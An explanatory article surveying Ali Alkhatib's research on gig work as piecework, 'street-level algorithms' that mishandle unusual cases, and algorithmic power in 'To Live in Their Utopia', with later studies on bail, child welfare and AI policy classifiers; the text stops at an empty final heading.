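# Ali Alkhatib on algorithmic bureaucracy, AI power and AI hype

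## Alkhatib's career and the comparison of gig work with piecework

Ali Alkhatib is a critic of artificial intelligence (AI) and a researcher in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use and live with computers. Most of his work concerns algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, together with the organisation that runs it. Drivers deal with such a system when an app suspends them, as do loan applicants when a bank's software turns them down. Alkhatib treats the problems people have with these systems as social and political, and draws on anthropology and history to explain them.

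Alkhatib earned degrees in anthropology and informatics at the University of California, Irvine, in 2014. He then studied computer science at Stanford "for a few years while pursuing a PhD", according to *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* (Thomas, 2020), which announced his fellowship at the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics. He was later the centre's interim director. It is unclear whether he finished the doctorate. The centre, renamed the Center for AI & Data Ethics in 2023, lists him in *Who We Are* with "PhD Stanford University, 2022", but the years in that list look like fellowship years, and other biographies mention only study at Stanford.

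By March 2024, Alkhatib was Data Science Fellow at Logic(s), a magazine that covers technology from Black, Asian and queer perspectives, according to Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (2024). Incite, a Columbia University institute, helped relaunch the magazine, and its *Logic(s) Magazine* dates that project from 2023 to 2025. Alkhatib has also published essays independently, and their tone has hardened. *Destroy AI* (2024) defends sabotage of AI systems as a valid response to harm. In Offscreen's *Ali Alkhatib*, a magazine profile from his time as interim director, he calls himself "an anthropologist shouting at engineers".

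Machine learning uses past cases, called training data, where nobody can write down a rule, such as one that tells a computer what a pedestrian looks like. People label many thousands of photographs as showing a pedestrian or not. The program starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers, uses it to classify a photograph and compares the result with the label. A procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to make the error smaller. After many rounds the formula is mostly right on the labelled photographs, and its developers apply it to new ones. The formula therefore depends on which photographs were used and on who labelled them, often people working through an online platform for a few cents a picture.

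### Piecework as a precedent

Workers of this kind are among the subjects of Alkhatib's first major paper, *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (2017). The co-authors were Michael Bernstein, Alkhatib's adviser at Stanford, and Margaret Levi, a political scientist who has written on trade unions. The three argued that "on-demand work" is a modern form of piecework, in which an employer splits work into small tasks and pays for output, not time. Their term covers both crowd work, such as labelling images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and gig work, meaning app-based jobs such as driving for Uber. The paper won an honourable mention at CHI, the main conference in the field.

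The three took up questions that researchers on crowd work were already asking: how complex can the work become, how finely can employers divide it, and what happens to the workers? For each question, they examined the history of piecework, identified the mechanism that seemed to have decided the outcome, and asked whether computers had changed that mechanism. They gathered no new field data; fieldwork belonged to the wider project. Stanford's *Collective Action and Governance in an Online Piecework Economy* sets out plans to study people in data entry, domestic service and driving, and then launch a platform that gig workers would govern themselves. The historical paper is the only publication listed there.

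The history starts in the nineteenth century, when the astronomer George Airy needed tables that sailors could use to find their position by the stars. The job seemed to require trained mathematicians, but Airy broke the calculations into steps that took only arithmetic, logarithms and elementary algebra. He posted them to young men known as computers and paid for each finished piece. Two computers did each calculation separately and another person compared their answers, which made checking quick. Airy also cut the computers' careers short by dismissing them when they turned 23, and they had almost no chance to organise because they had little contact with each other.

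Piecework then spread to farms, where one writer of the time described payment for each living foal, and to clothing, where manufacturers delivered cloth to people's homes and later collected the finished garments. In London, teenage women known as "match-girls" assembled matches in factories and handled white phosphorus, which could disfigure the bones and kill. An arbitrary deduction from one worker's pay set off their strike of 1888, which they won. Alkhatib and colleagues give this strike great weight. Citing the historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb, they report that union membership grew from 20% of eligible workers to over 60% in the following thirty years, though one strike can hardly account for so large a rise.

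Piecework peaked in the Second World War. The share of metal workers on piece rates rose from 11% in 1938 to 60% in 1942, and by 1961 it was down to 8%. The first two figures come from a study of British wartime engineering and the last from an American labour journal, so the series appears to combine two countries. It supports the wartime rise but doesn't show how far piecework then fell in Britain. The paper relies on the economists Robert Hart and Elizabeth Roberts to explain the decline. In their account, employers found subtler incentives, such as rewards for whole teams, and industries that used piece rates moved abroad. Much of the remaining work also had too many dimensions of quality to be priced by the piece.

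### How complex the work can become

An employer who pays by the piece has to decide whether each piece deserves payment. This is easy for matches but close to impossible for scientific research, since nobody knows in advance how many attempts a step will take. Where quality is harder to measure than quantity, piece rates push people towards quantity. The first prediction rests on this mechanism, in which the difficulty of evaluating work limits its complexity, even when the workers have the skill for more complex work.

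Computers have made workers' lack of skill less of a limit. London taxi drivers train hard to memorise the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge, whereas a newcomer with Google Maps can drive for Uber straight away. Software can also coordinate a complicated process when each step is simple, much as Airy did on paper, and by 2017 researchers had used it to have crowds write encyclopedia articles and news summaries. But evaluating work had become hardly any easier, since platform ratings were notoriously inflated and the quality of a logo remained a matter of taste. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore expected on-demand work to reach many more occupations without producing far more complex results than piecework had.

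The trade in expert training data is probably the best test of this so far. AI developers now want lawyers, doctors and mathematicians to write hard problems and grade the answers of AI models, which is far more complex work than labelling photographs. Companies such as Mercor recruit these experts online, project by project. But Mercor advertises much of the work at hourly rates, which makes it time-work arranged through a platform. That fits the paper's reasoning rather well, because if checking an answer takes a second expert nearly as long as writing it took the first, paying for time is simpler. Complex work has therefore come to the platforms, but partly without the piece rate. This supports the paper's reasoning more than its forecast, although the forecast was too imprecise to fail outright, since the paper gives no measure of complexity and no date.

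### How finely employers can divide it

According to the paper, the division of labour under piecework went through four stages. Airy split an expert's task so that amateurs could do it. Railway companies then applied the method to skilled engineers. Under scientific management, the programme of the engineer Frederick Taylor, his followers timed each operation with a stopwatch and set pay accordingly. Finally, during the war, factories short of skilled men trained each woman for one narrow operation rather than the whole trade, which an apprenticeship would have taught.

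The difficulty of measuring work held this process back for a long time. The Santa Fe Railway needed clerks, inspectors and "efficiency experts" to set a standard time for thousands of operations, and there was no point in making a task smaller than someone could usefully time. On a platform, software can record every click, scroll and keystroke at almost no cost, and a researcher can reorganise the whole workflow with a few lines of code. Some experimental microtasks took a fraction of a second. Alkhatib and colleagues judged that on-demand work had already passed through the first three stages, and that narrow training would probably follow, perhaps with online courses as proof of skill in one specialised kind of task.

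They also saw that the limit on dividing work had shifted from how finely it could be timed to how much mental effort it demands. People who edit neighbouring paragraphs without seeing the whole text edit them inconsistently. Switching to a new task takes attention, and piece rates do not pay for that or for the time spent finding the next task. A hypothetical task that pays 10 cents and takes 20 seconds works out at $18 an hour. If finding it and reading the instructions takes another 20 seconds, the worker earns $9 an hour. If the task is then cut in half, with half the pay and the same 20 seconds of overhead, the rate falls to $6. They conclude that dividing work further is a poor choice once a task takes more effort to understand than to do.

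Later evidence supports their account of unpaid time. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on digital gig work from 2015 to 2024 and report that payment by the task leaves out the time workers spend learning tools or waiting for work. The training, however, has not arrived. Most of the jobs in this literature are short tasks with few chances to learn anything, and workers who want tutorials or certificates have limited access to them. In hindsight, the wartime parallel was weak here, because factories trained women only when they had no qualified workers left to hire. A platform that recruits across the world seldom has that problem, and the 2017 paper itself mentions that plenty of experts were already available on Upwork, a site for freelancers. Cheap measurement carried over to platforms and explains why tasks are divided more finely, but the labour shortage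 that led to the training did not carry over.

### What happens to the workers

Managers came to regard pieceworkers as adversaries, although early advocates of piecework had thought it would reconcile the two sides, since both would gain from more output. Machine-shop workers slowed down to mislead efficiency experts. Workers also bonded over the independence that managers exploited. The match-girls, who worked under one roof, had a reputation for brashness, pooled their money to buy clothes and protected one another fiercely.

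A crowd worker on Mechanical Turk may work for a dozen clients in a day, each of whom sees the worker only as a string of letters and digits. Workers talk to each other on outside forums that many never visit. Enforcing collective action is even harder. Strikers could block a factory gate and persuade others to join them, but an online worker cannot change what other workers see or do. Two early projects tried to address these problems. Turkopticon let workers rate clients, and Dynamo helped them plan joint campaigns. Alkhatib and colleagues predicted that dispersion would keep collective action weak until workers had platforms for coordinating and exerting pressure. They suggested building these into the marketplaces, for instance by letting a group of workers reject a task together.

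This has remained true of crowd work. Rahman and Sultana describe platforms that suspend people without notice and ignore their complaints, while few of the audits and outside reviews that researchers have proposed exist in practice. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 devoted an episode to the reporter Niamh McIntyre's investigation of East African data labellers. The labellers usually do not know who their real client is, which may be the US military, and this makes it hard for them to bargain.

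Drivers have done better. A California law of October 2025, Assembly Bill 1340, allows drivers for apps such as Uber and Lyft to unionise and bargain collectively while they remain independent contractors. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses the dispersion of workers by requiring platforms to give them a way to contact each other privately and to reach their representatives. This is close to what the 2017 paper proposed, though the paper addressed designers rather than legislators. It is not yet clear how much organising will follow. But drivers work in the same city and wait in the same airport queues, while microtask workers may be on different continents. Treating both as "on-demand work" does little harm when the question is how finely tasks divide, but it hides this difference, which matters most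 for collective action.

The paper's broadest forecast was about geography. When piecework largely disappeared from the United States, outsourcing moved it and its abuses to other countries. Alkhatib and his co-authors thought on-demand work might similarly lead to flexible careers in rich countries and a large unskilled workforce in poor ones. The review by Rahman and Sultana is consistent with the part of the forecast about poor countries. They report that workers from economically vulnerable regions often earn less than the minimum wage, and that some allocation algorithms offer people fewer tasks because of where they live.

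### Where the analogy breaks down

Alkhatib and colleagues concede that the past is an imperfect guide and name several differences between piecework and gig work. A pieceworker who shirked risked losing a job that was hard to replace, while an online worker can change clients within the hour. Software is also quicker to rearrange than factory machinery was.

They leave out a larger difference. Much crowd work produces training data, and with enough of it software can take over the task, as it largely has with routine transcription. The matches that pieceworkers made could not be used to automate match-making in this way. None of the reasons the paper gives for the decline of piecework resembles this, so the history of piecework is little help in judging whether on-demand work might shrink because its own output replaces it. The difference also weakens the hopeful part of the comparison,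 in which a grim beginning led to a century of strong unions, because those unions had time to form while employers still needed the labour.

In a factory, a foreman decided whether a flawed piece deserved payment, and could listen to an explanation. On the platforms, algorithms do much of this work, and Alkhatib and his co-authors suspected that more human management would resolve many of the tensions. They cited a 1984 argument that when performance is difficult to evaluate, a manager's subjective judgement is better than a simple but defective measure of output. They did not explain why software works so badly in cases a foreman could have settled, and Alkhatib and Bernstein returned to that problem two years later.

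## Street-level algorithms: why software mishandles unusual cases

In *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), Alkhatib and Bernstein compared software that makes decisions about people with the officials who used to make those decisions. They drew on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who constantly deal with citizens, work fairly independently and can greatly affect citizens' lives. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so these officials have to work out how a rule applies to the person in front of them. Lipsky claimed that their decisions are the policy in effect, whatever the official policy may be. For example, if police officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the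 real limit is higher than the posted one.

In their 2019 paper, Alkhatib and Bernstein define a street-level algorithm as an algorithmic system that directly makes decisions of this kind about people. Examples are software that freezes payment accounts, reverses Wikipedia edits or ranks posts in a news feed. The algorithm's decisions also add up to a policy, which may differ from the company's published one. Alkhatib and Bernstein wanted to know why these decisions so often strike people as senseless.

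### Deciding first and learning afterwards

Their explanation is about when a rule gets refined. Suppose a student asks to join a class without having taken the required course, because she learned the material at work. The teacher has never seen such a case, but he can ask what the requirement is for, conclude that it exists to keep out students who would be lost, and let her in. He has refined the rule before applying it, and the next student like her will benefit. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this ability reflexivity.

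A machine-learning classifier, by contrast, decides a new case before it can learn from it. Training on past cases gives it a boundary between, say, acceptable and unacceptable videos. A new video gets the decision for whichever side it falls on, even if the training data contained nothing like it. The boundary moves only if somebody later notices the error, corrects the label and retrains the software, and often nobody does. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions, has the same problem because the reward comes after the action. Developers can send cases with low confidence scores to a person, but this catches only some of the errors, since a classifier may assign high confidence to a case unlike any in its training data.

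The paper's main example comes from Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested because the company was applying its ban on nudity to photographs of them breastfeeding. Facebook made an exception, but its moderators soon met cases that the exception did not settle, such as photographs in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The moderators debated what the exception was for and worked out a boundary as the cases came in. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity removed several of these kinds of photograph by applying a boundary it already had.

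The example fits the theory only partly. Facebook reconsidered its ban only after the protests, so the company, much like software, learned from its mistakes afterwards. Its moderators could also stop and argue, which a police officer in the middle of a bar fight cannot. People can rethink a rule before they apply it, but many of the officials Lipsky describes often have no time to do so. An officer who has no time to find out who started a fight arrests both people, and judges in crowded city courts set bail without knowing the defendant's background.

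### YouTube, Mechanical Turk and bail

YouTube uses classifiers to decide which videos may carry advertising, and creators earn no advertising income from a video that fails. By 2018 the software was marking videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. Some creators found that a video could earn money again after they removed the word "transgender" from its title and changed nothing else. Meanwhile, the software approved fake cartoons in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig, and some violent cartoons reached YouTube Kids.

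Alkhatib and Bernstein compare this software to the police who supervise street performers. An officer can see that an act is new and consider whether the law should apply. YouTube's classifier classified new videos based on older ones, even as the way people talked about gender was changing. It could make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone corrected it. Creators began asking viewers for money through Patreon instead.

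Novelty probably explains only part of the problem. The two authors describe YouTube as a place where transgender people had earlier been able to speak candidly about their lives, so the company had plenty of examples it could have used to correct its software. An error that depends on one word in a title looks more like neglect of a group the company already knew than difficulty with a new kind of case.

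Mechanical Turk fits the theory better. Clients there can refuse to pay for work, and software often decides by comparing an answer with other workers' answers or a model answer. Many tasks have more than one sensible reading, so a careful worker who chooses the less common one looks the same to the software as a careless worker, loses the payment and may find it harder to get more work. A foreman could have judged the odd answer against the particular task. More data is seldom available, because clients tend to hire crowd workers when they have none.

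The third case is bail. American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and researchers have found that such systems recommend against bail for black men disproportionately often. But Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), estimated that following an algorithm could reduce jailing by about 40% with no rise in crime. Mullainathan, a co-author of that study, points out that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones, so courts could reduce both jailing and crime. Judges also disagree about similar defendants, and the same judge may decide differently from one day to the next.

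The 40% figure comes from a simulation in which the algorithm decides. The gains have been much smaller in real courts, where judges make the decisions. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reviews studies of courts that adopted risk scores and reports that the effect on jail numbers was often negligible or faded within months.

Kleinberg's estimate and the 2019 theory are compatible, because the estimate concerns averages and the theory concerns exceptions. Software could make better decisions than judges over thousands of ordinary defendants and still misjudge one whose circumstances it has no way to record. But the theory's focus on exceptions makes bail an awkward example for Alkhatib and Bernstein. Black men are not rare in American courts, and bias against them across thousands of cases has more to do with prejudice in past records than with novelty. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge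 that the records are biased, and argue that missing records are a second problem.

### Why more data may not help

Each further trait that matters to a decision makes a particular combination rarer. As an illustration, take seven independent traits, each of which one person in ten has. Only one person in ten million has all seven. The expected number of such people in a set of records is the number of records multiplied by that frequency:

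- 100,000 records × 1/10,000,000 = 0.01 people
- 10,000,000 records × 1/10,000,000 = 1 person

A hundred times as much data adds one example on average, and there is still a 37% chance that it contains none. Alkhatib and Bernstein therefore regard adding data as almost a waste of resources for such rare cases. They connect this to intersectionality, the idea that being both a woman and a person of color, for instance, is more than the sum of the two traits.

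However, a classifier does not always need an exact precedent. If each trait affects the outcome in the same way regardless of the others, software can learn the seven effects separately from common cases and add them up. The calculation matters only when the combined effect differs from that sum, and the paper contains no estimate of how often that happens. The possibility of new combinations does explain why courts let people argue that their circumstances are unique, since a judge who has not seen a combination before can still listen to the argument.

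### Remedies and their limits

Alkhatib and Bernstein looked to public administration for remedies. They want appeals to go to someone other than the developers, staff or model behind the original decision. They also want organisations to decide in advance how they will compensate people for lost income, and to explain people's rights in plain language. Internal audits, outside reviews and courts would check the system as a whole.

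They also propose showing people the cases that the software treated as similar to theirs. Many classifiers turn each case into a list of numbers, and similar cases get similar lists. YouTube could show a creator the few videos whose lists are closest to that of the rejected one. If the software had grouped a talk about gender identity with sexual videos, the creator could then point to that exact error. In bail decisions, the similar cases involve other defendants, so a court would have to protect their privacy.

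Nearly all of this happens after the decision. It shortens the wait for a correction, and compensation reduces what people lose while they wait. But the first person with a new kind of case still has to suffer the error and complain.

The fairness of an appeal to a person also depends on that person. Alkhatib and Bernstein admit that officials have often used their discretion to discriminate. Their examples include insurance guidelines that treated racially mixed neighbourhoods as less safe than white ones, and police in Boston who took payments from organised crime. Even a teacher who grants every request for an exception may end up favouring men, because women are less likely to ask.

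### Officials who work with the software

The 2019 paper mostly concerns software that replaces an official. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, replied that people usually remain somewhere in the system, and that automation moves their discretion without removing it. They drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly with rules for almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them power over the factories. Something similar happened in Los Angeles, where software ranked homeless people for housing using a survey. Staff at different agencies judged the same applicants differently and had their own ideas about how to record the answers, so whoever filled in the form made part of the decision.

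Riley found the same among pretrial officers, who prepare risk scores for American judges. She interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Two officers at one agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. When a defendant was close to a cutoff, another officer would change an answer to see whether the recommendation changed. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, but they can get around the limit by adding written comments for the court.

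Some of this is the reflexivity that Alkhatib and Bernstein meant. As an example of an unusual case, one officer described a person with no criminal record who is charged with arson. The tool recommends release, and the officer's agency adds a supervision plan because there is so little information about the person. Other officers recommended jail for people accused of sex offences because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. One said they would rather override the computer and let the judge override them.

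Caseworkers in child welfare also alter the inputs, often for the child's sake. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years at a Wisconsin agency, drawing on 20 interviews and observation of 80 meetings. The state requires the agency to use CANS, a 104-item assessment of a child's needs. Software turns the answers into recommended mental health services, a level of foster care and a payment to the foster parents. Only the last 30 days count. One child became severely ill every holiday season, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. The staff expected this and edited the scores beforehand. They also exaggerated needs to avoid losing scarce foster homes, since the payment falls when a child improves.

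Each edit may be reasonable, but together they make the records unreliable. Saxena and Guha found that the data no longer reflected the children's real needs, and software retrained on it would learn the workarounds. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that a system could at least learn after a decision, but in this agency even that looks doubtful.

The same agency had developed a tool called 7ei, which worked better. Staff used it to score seven aspects of a family's situation, such as the child's relationships, and to discuss how they changed over time. The tool did not produce a verdict. Using it took a good deal of training, supervision and extra meetings, so it did not save labour.

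In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked Danish caseworkers which decisions they would hand over to software. At a workshop of about 35 caseworkers, participants voted on the case of an invented job seeker with arthritis and signs of depression. Requesting medical records seemed simple. Nine would let software decide, 14 wanted its advice and nobody rejected using it. Moving the person to a less demanding internship was more contentious, with one vote for automation, 13 for advice and seven for neither.

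The researchers then interviewed caseworkers and observed meetings for nine hours, and found that the decision was more complicated than it had seemed. A client may take a request for records as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker has to choose when to ask. One caseworker had a client whose cannabis use did not excuse her from the legal demands on job seekers. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway, so that the client could concentrate on starting treatment. This is discretion in Lipsky's sense, and it depended on knowing what the demands were for.

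Flügge and colleagues also object to calling YouTube's software a street-level bureaucrat, because a private platform has no democratic accountability and no legal duty of equal treatment. This does little to weaken the explanation of errors, since a classifier has the same fixed boundary whoever owns it. The objection matters more for remedies, because citizens can often enforce a right of appeal against a public office, while a platform may offer appeals on whatever terms it likes.

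The field studies give mixed evidence on whether discretion is good or bad. In the research Riley reviews, judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants, while child welfare workers' overrides may have reduced racial disparities. Having a person in the loop is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. Its effect depends on who the person is, how much time they have and what they fear.

### Models that read the policy first

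Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that software might take over the role of officials if it could reflect on an unusual case and the consequences of its decision before deciding. In 2019, they saw no sign that it could. Today's language models can read a policy and reason about a case before they classify it, so the best available software is no longer limited to a boundary fixed in advance.

OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The user supplies a policy along with the text to be judged, and can change the policy by rewriting it, without retraining the model. In OpenAI's own test, the models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted only if it was right on all of them. The larger model was right about 46% of the time, slightly more often than the company's much larger GPT-5. OpenAI also reported that a conventional classifier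 trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. The scoring was strict and models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to what models can do now. But it does show that a model could read the policy first and still apply it incorrectly.

Applying a policy correctly is also not quite what the theory calls for, since the teacher in the earlier example did well by departing from the rule. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Precedent influenced the model, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges, and instructing the model to decide more like a human judge did not work. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a different legal problem. It followed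 the law every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

These results count against human judges at least as much as against the models. A judge who is swayed by a likeable defendant is not reconsidering what the law is for, and a defendant would often prefer the consistent model. But neither experiment measures reflexivity. A test of that would need cases where the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose, as it did with the breastfeeding photographs, and a comparison with what people conclude after careful thought. Current models can discuss such a conflict, but whether they would act on it depends partly on the organisation, which would have to let software depart from the written policy as the Danish caseworker did.

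Reasoning about every case is also slow and expensive. OpenAI has described using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines. The problem described in 2019 then returns at an earlier stage, because an unusual case that a classifier confidently misjudges may never reach the reasoning model.

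## "To Live in Their Utopia": why algorithmic systems produce absurd outcomes

Alkhatib came to think the 2019 theory was incomplete. It explains why software gets an unusual case wrong, but he admitted in a blog post, *utopia and loose threads*, that he "didn't have a good answer" for why AI systems end up in those situations. For instance, the theory doesn't explain why a company would let software make decisions about transgender people when the software has no way to describe them.

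He tried to answer this in "To Live in Their Utopia: Why Algorithmic Systems Create Absurd Outcomes", a paper for the 2021 CHI conference. In passages quoted in VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021), he names power as a cause of harm alongside biased data and code, and compares large algorithmic systems to sprawling administrative states.

In Alkhatib's argument, a model builds a simplified world out of its training data, and the institution that uses the model treats this world as the real one. The institution also controls something people need, such as a benefit or an audience, so it can impose its decisions whether or not people agree. Those whose lives don't fit the simplified world must conform or take the penalty. Alkhatib calls this world a utopia because everything in it has an explanation in the data, and he writes that AIs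 "exhort us to live in their utopia".

### The forest and the map

The argument starts with the political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments simplify society so that officials can count and manage it from a distance. Scott called the result an abridged map. One of his main examples is scientific forestry, which Places Journal's *Tree Thinking* dates to Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century.

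Alkhatib retells the story in an earlier post, *digital forests*. Timber was scarce, and foresters wanted to know how much a forest could yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann marked out a typical plot and sent people into it with nails in a different colour for each size of tree. Someone who set out with ten red nails and returned with four had found six trees of that size. If the plot covered a hundredth of the forest, the whole forest held about 600 of them.

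The count left out birds, fungi and the people who hunted there, which did little harm until German foresters rebuilt the forest to match the count. They cleared the underbrush and fallen leaves and planted only Norway spruce, in a grid. The first generation of trees did well, so the damage took 70 or 80 years to show. Pests that thrived on spruce multiplied, the soil lost the animals that had renewed it, and trees of the same age were all vulnerable to the same storms. The second generation was 20 to 30% less productive, and some forests did far worse.

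Alkhatib sees a similar change on the web. Designers counted clicks because they had few other ways to tell what interested people. Then sites began to promote whatever attracted clicks, and clickbait spread, as the pests had. In a talk on the paper, quoted by InApps, he describes the general shift as moving from "making sense of the world" to "making the world make sense".

With people, this process can also hide its own errors. When transgender creators retitled their videos, YouTube had fewer acceptable videos that used the word "transgender". Software trained on the later videos would have even less chance to learn that the word was harmless. Alkhatib writes that whatever the map omits becomes a target "of erasure", according to a reader's online notes on the paper, also titled *To Live in their Utopia*.

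But people can adapt in ways that spruce trees cannot. The essayist Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, expects new local knowledge to grow up around AI systems as people find ways to make them seem to work. The child welfare staff who edited scores before the holidays had already done this. Such workarounds may let a bad system last longer than a bad forest, but they create extra work and false records.

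### Why the people in charge fail to notice

Scott's forest shows how simplification does damage. Alkhatib draws on *The Utopia of Rules* (2015) by the anthropologist David Graeber to explain why powerful institutions can remain ignorant of that damage. Graeber had argued in *Dead zones of the imagination* that people who can enforce their wishes have little need to understand those they command, while the people under them have to keep working out what the powerful want. He called this effort interpretive labour. In one of his examples, American high school students are asked to write an essay imagining a day as the opposite sex. Girls tend to write long, detailed essays, while many boys refuse to write anything.

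Alkhatib finds the same imbalance on platforms. In an interview with Analytics India Magazine, *Is AI Disconnected from Reality?*, he recalls gig workers who learned to trick their apps and YouTubers who use slang to get past the advertising software. They study the algorithm constantly, while the company can ignore what any one of them thinks. Graeber's account applies only loosely here, because it traces this indifference to force, and he described the police as "bureaucrats with weapons". YouTube has no police, but creators can't easily find its audience elsewhere, which may be enough to produce the same indifference.

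The sociologist Ruha Benjamin helps explain who suffers from these outcomes. In *Race to the Future?*, Aliotta and Torres Velert summarise her term "New Jim Code" as technology that looks neutral or progressive but upholds racism. The name plays on Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South. In *Race after Technology*, Benjamin (2019) discusses a television satire about a company whose sensors fail to detect its Black employees. The company keeps the sensors and installs separate, manually operated drinking fountains. Later it hires white people on the minimum wage to follow Black employees and trigger the sensors.

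Alkhatib also values Benjamin's use of "thin description", the anthropologist John Jackson's term for the limits of what even a careful observer can know about other people. A database describes people in much less depth than an anthropologist's notes do, so an institution that relies on a database has more reason to be modest about what it knows.

The paper's examples involve people whom designers did not treat as the default. Under models that ignore transgender identity, trans people must "shed an identity they can't". Police facial recognition misidentifies people of colour because its training data consists largely of white men. Software trained on prison records picks up the high rate at which the United States imprisons Black people, but not the history of policing behind it. Designers who fit the default may never notice such problems, a risk that Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein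 call the "privilege hazard".

These problems call for different remedies. Developers can reduce facial recognition errors by adding more faces to the training data, but adding more prison records would only repeat the results of the same policing. More accurate facial recognition could also make life worse for people the police already watch too closely, which is a good reason to ask about power as well as accuracy.

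### The household with $8

The most useful example, in *utopia and loose threads*, is a model that has to account for why one person has $8 while the neighbours have $250,000. It has no data on slavery or white supremacy, so it attributes the gap to the postcode or something else in its records.

Alkhatib gives no source for the figures, but they match *The Color of Wealth in Boston*, a 2015 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report by Ana Patricia Muñoz and colleagues. Median household net worth in the Boston metropolitan area was $247,500 for white households and $8 for nonimmigrant African-American households, so about half of the latter owned at most $8 more than they owed. The survey was small and covered the whole metropolitan area, not next-door neighbors.

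This matters because a postcode can't explain a gap between people who share one. It can appear to explain a gap between segregated districts. Suppose that every white household in a city has $250,000 and every Black household has $8. District A is 90% Black and district B is 90% white. Their average wealth is:

- District A: 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $250,000 = $25,007
- District B: 0.1 × $8 + 0.9 × $250,000 = $225,001

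A model given only a household's district will predict these averages, which are correct for the district as a whole but don't match any household in it. If a Black family moved from A to B, its predicted wealth would rise by almost $200,000, but its real wealth would stay at $8. A lender that relied on the model would also underestimate the wealth of every white family in A.

Adding race to the data would make every prediction in this invented city exact. But it would not explain the gap, and a careless lender might mistake race itself for the cause. A lender that only wants to know who has money may not need the explanation, but a government that wants to close the gap needs to know how it arose.

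Alkhatib's own explanation, that the poorer person's ancestors were slaves, is also incomplete. The Boston report put the median for Caribbean Black households at $12,000, though many of their ancestors were enslaved too. A fuller account would include later discrimination in housing and jobs.

He also wrote that a computational model cannot "wrap itself around" the historical answer. That claim is out of date, since any good chatbot can now explain how slavery and housing discrimination contributed to the gap. But a bank's scoring model does not use that knowledge, and the bank can keep using postcodes even if its staff know the history.

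### Who can leave

A bad prediction does little harm to someone who can ignore it. Alkhatib told Analytics India Magazine that he likes having algorithmic systems organise things in his life, but that he considers it essential to be able to pull away when a system starts to go wrong.

Leaving can also correct the institution, since a service that misjudges people has to improve or lose them as users. If they can't leave, it can carry on with its mistaken picture of them. Alkhatib argues that such a system will "drift further and further away from reality" even if, before launch, its developers removed the bias from the data and did everything else right.

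Dependence also changes how much harm a rule does. Alkhatib writes that one parking ticket could ruin a poor woman, while hundreds would mean nothing to Jeff Bezos. He thought a permanent Twitter suspension would disrupt Donald Trump's life less than a temporary one would disrupt the life of a Black woman building a career on the platform. His gravest example is sex workers, who used online forums to warn each other about clients. Platforms shut them out after FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 American law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution, and he writes that some have died since.

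Graeber observed that players can walk away from the rules of a game whenever they like. People with money and influence elsewhere can walk away from a platform's rules in much the same way. Powerful users may also be able to negotiate. Apple suspended Facebook's developer access over spyware that Facebook had paid teenagers to install, then restored it. Alkhatib doubts that Apple would have done the same for a small developer. He also claims that YouTube's biggest stars have inside contacts, but says this is based on rumour.

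Governments run many of the systems that are hardest to leave. *The Automated Administrative State* mentions software that evaluated teachers in Texas, software that terminated unemployment benefits in Michigan, and the federal No-Fly List, which confused people with similar names.

Michigan's system fits each step of Alkhatib's argument. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, and therefore to have lied when claiming benefits. The state accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

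The No-Fly List is a less tidy example because it also caught government officials. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him, and that clearing his name took more than three weeks and calls to the Secretary of Homeland Security. He could use his influence to clear his name, but it hadn't kept him from being stopped.

The ability to leave also protects small groups less than large ones. If a service misjudges 1% of its users and they all quit, it keeps the other 99%, and its operators may never find out what went wrong. The users who quit are better off if they have an alternative, but the system hardly changes.

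### Useful simplifications

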